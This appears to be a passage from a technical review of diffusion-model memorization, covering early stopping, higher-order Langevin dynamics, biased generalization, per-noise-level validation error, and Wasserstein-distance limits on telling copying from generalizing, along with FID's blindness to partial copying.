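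They explain the delay with a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. This network learns along independent directions, each at its own speed. The fast directions capture structure that the training set shares with the data distribution, and their speed does not depend on the number of examples. The slow directions fit the individual examples, and for a very large network the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of examples.

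This suggests stopping training once the images are good but before the network fits individual examples. Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026), in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, object that it is hard to judge when to stop, especially if the validation data are biased. They change the diffusion process instead. They treat the image as a position and give it a velocity, and optionally an acceleration, so that the learned score acts on the image only indirectly. This smooths out rapid changes in the score, which contain much of the information about individual training images. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the modified models started copying later in training and copied less than ordinary ones, but their FIDs were similar, so a developer comparing FIDs would see little reason to prefer them.

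### Dependence on the training set without copies

Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss should prevent most copying, but it does not make a model independent of its training set. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 small gray CelebA faces. As in the disjoint-halves experiment, they gave the networks the same noise and compared the faces they produced. Faces from different networks became more alike early in training, then began to differ again well before the held-out loss reached its minimum. At the minimum, some faces resembled the closest face in their own network's training set without reproducing it. By the 1/3 rule, the average share of copies never exceeded one in a thousand.

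Neither a search for copies nor the held-out loss would have revealed this phase. FID probably wouldn't have either, since it stayed so flat in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, which used the same kind of images and even included outright copying.

With real faces, the researchers could only compare networks with each other. To compare a network with the truth, they generated sequences of 16 symbols from a tree of rules, for which they could calculate the best possible denoiser exactly. They trained networks on 12,000 sequences and compared the output with fresh sequences from the same rules. The output became too similar to the training sequences while the held-out loss was still falling. When the researchers added noise to sequences and had the network remove it, the network with the lowest held-out loss recovered training sequences more often than new ones. An earlier checkpoint had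 recovered both at similar rates.

The mathematics shows how both things can happen at once. Let x₀ be the true sequence, x̂ the best possible guess from its noisy version, and x̂_θ the network's guess. Garnier-Brun and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

loss = −x̂·log x̂_θ − (x₀ − x̂)·log x̂_θ.

On new data, x₀ averages to x̂ for any given noisy input, so the second part averages to zero for any network. That leaves only the first part, which measures how far the network's output is from the best one. On training data, the second part can be negative, and training pushes it down. A network can therefore get closer to the best denoiser overall while its remaining errors increasingly shift its output toward the training examples.

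Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute this to the order in which networks learn: they learn coarse patterns first, and there are enough examples to learn these reliably. There may be too few examples of finer patterns, so the network approximates them from the particular examples it has, which still helps somewhat on new data. The biased phase was longer with 5,000 sequences and negligible with 70,000. The models and datasets were small, and the researchers did not test whether the phase occurs in large image generators.

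In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) studied larger networks, including the EDM2 models for ImageNet. They added the same amount of noise to training and validation images and compared the denoising errors. The validation error exceeded the training error mainly at intermediate noise levels. The relative difference grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. It also grew when they divided CIFAR-10 into more classes, leaving fewer examples per class, and gave the network the class of each image.

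The validation error itself eventually rose, so the held-out loss revealed part of the problem in this case. But a developer would need to measure this loss separately at each noise level, because an average over all levels could hide a rise at the intermediate ones.

Kaiser and Kollmann then used DINOv2 features to compare the network's guess at the finished image, at each step of generation, with real images of the same class. They measured its similarity to the 20 closest training images and to the 20 closest validation images. As training went on, the guesses became more similar to both sets, but they were more similar to the training images, and that gap widened. A comparison with validation images alone would have shown only improvement. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how this closer similarity to training images relates to copying in the finished images.

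### When copying and generalizing differ at all

As a training set grows, a model that reproduces it becomes harder to distinguish from one that has learned the data distribution, and with enough data the difference disappears. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) uses known results on the 2-Wasserstein distance to work out how much data this takes. For N samples in d dimensions, the expected distance between the training set and the distribution it was drawn from is at most a constant times N^(−1/(2d)) and always at least another constant times N^(−2/d).

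As d increases, the upper limit shrinks toward zero if N grows as fast as d^d, making copying equivalent to generalizing, but the lower limit does not shrink to zero if N grows only as a fixed power of d. For thumbnails with 3,072 values, d^d is about 10^10,713, far more than the number of possible thumbnails. With 1.28 million images, the lower limit is still 99% of its value for a single image. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, so fewer images are needed, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of directions. FID becomes less able to distinguish copying from generalizing at a much smaller N, because estimating means and covariances takes far less data.

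Buchanan and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting whether a trained model will memorize or generalize. They generate data from a mixture of Gaussians, so they know the best denoiser, and compare its training loss with that of a denoiser that stores as many training examples as the model has components. With more components, the second denoiser can store more examples and its training loss falls. They hypothesize that a trained model will memorize once storing examples gives the lower loss. In their experiments, the model size at which this happened accurately predicted when trained models switched from generalizing to memorizing. Nobody can calculate this size exactly for photographs, because the best denoiser is unknown.

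*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* also proves that a network must grow with the number of training images to represent the memorizing score function, while a smaller network can represent the true score function. A network that is small compared with its training set therefore cannot copy all of it.

A network could still copy part of its training set, and FID would hardly show it. Suppose a network stored a random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images, and generated nothing else. By the same scaling as before, its FID against the full training set would be below 0.7, which is lower than the 0.72 of the best generator trained to minimize FID.
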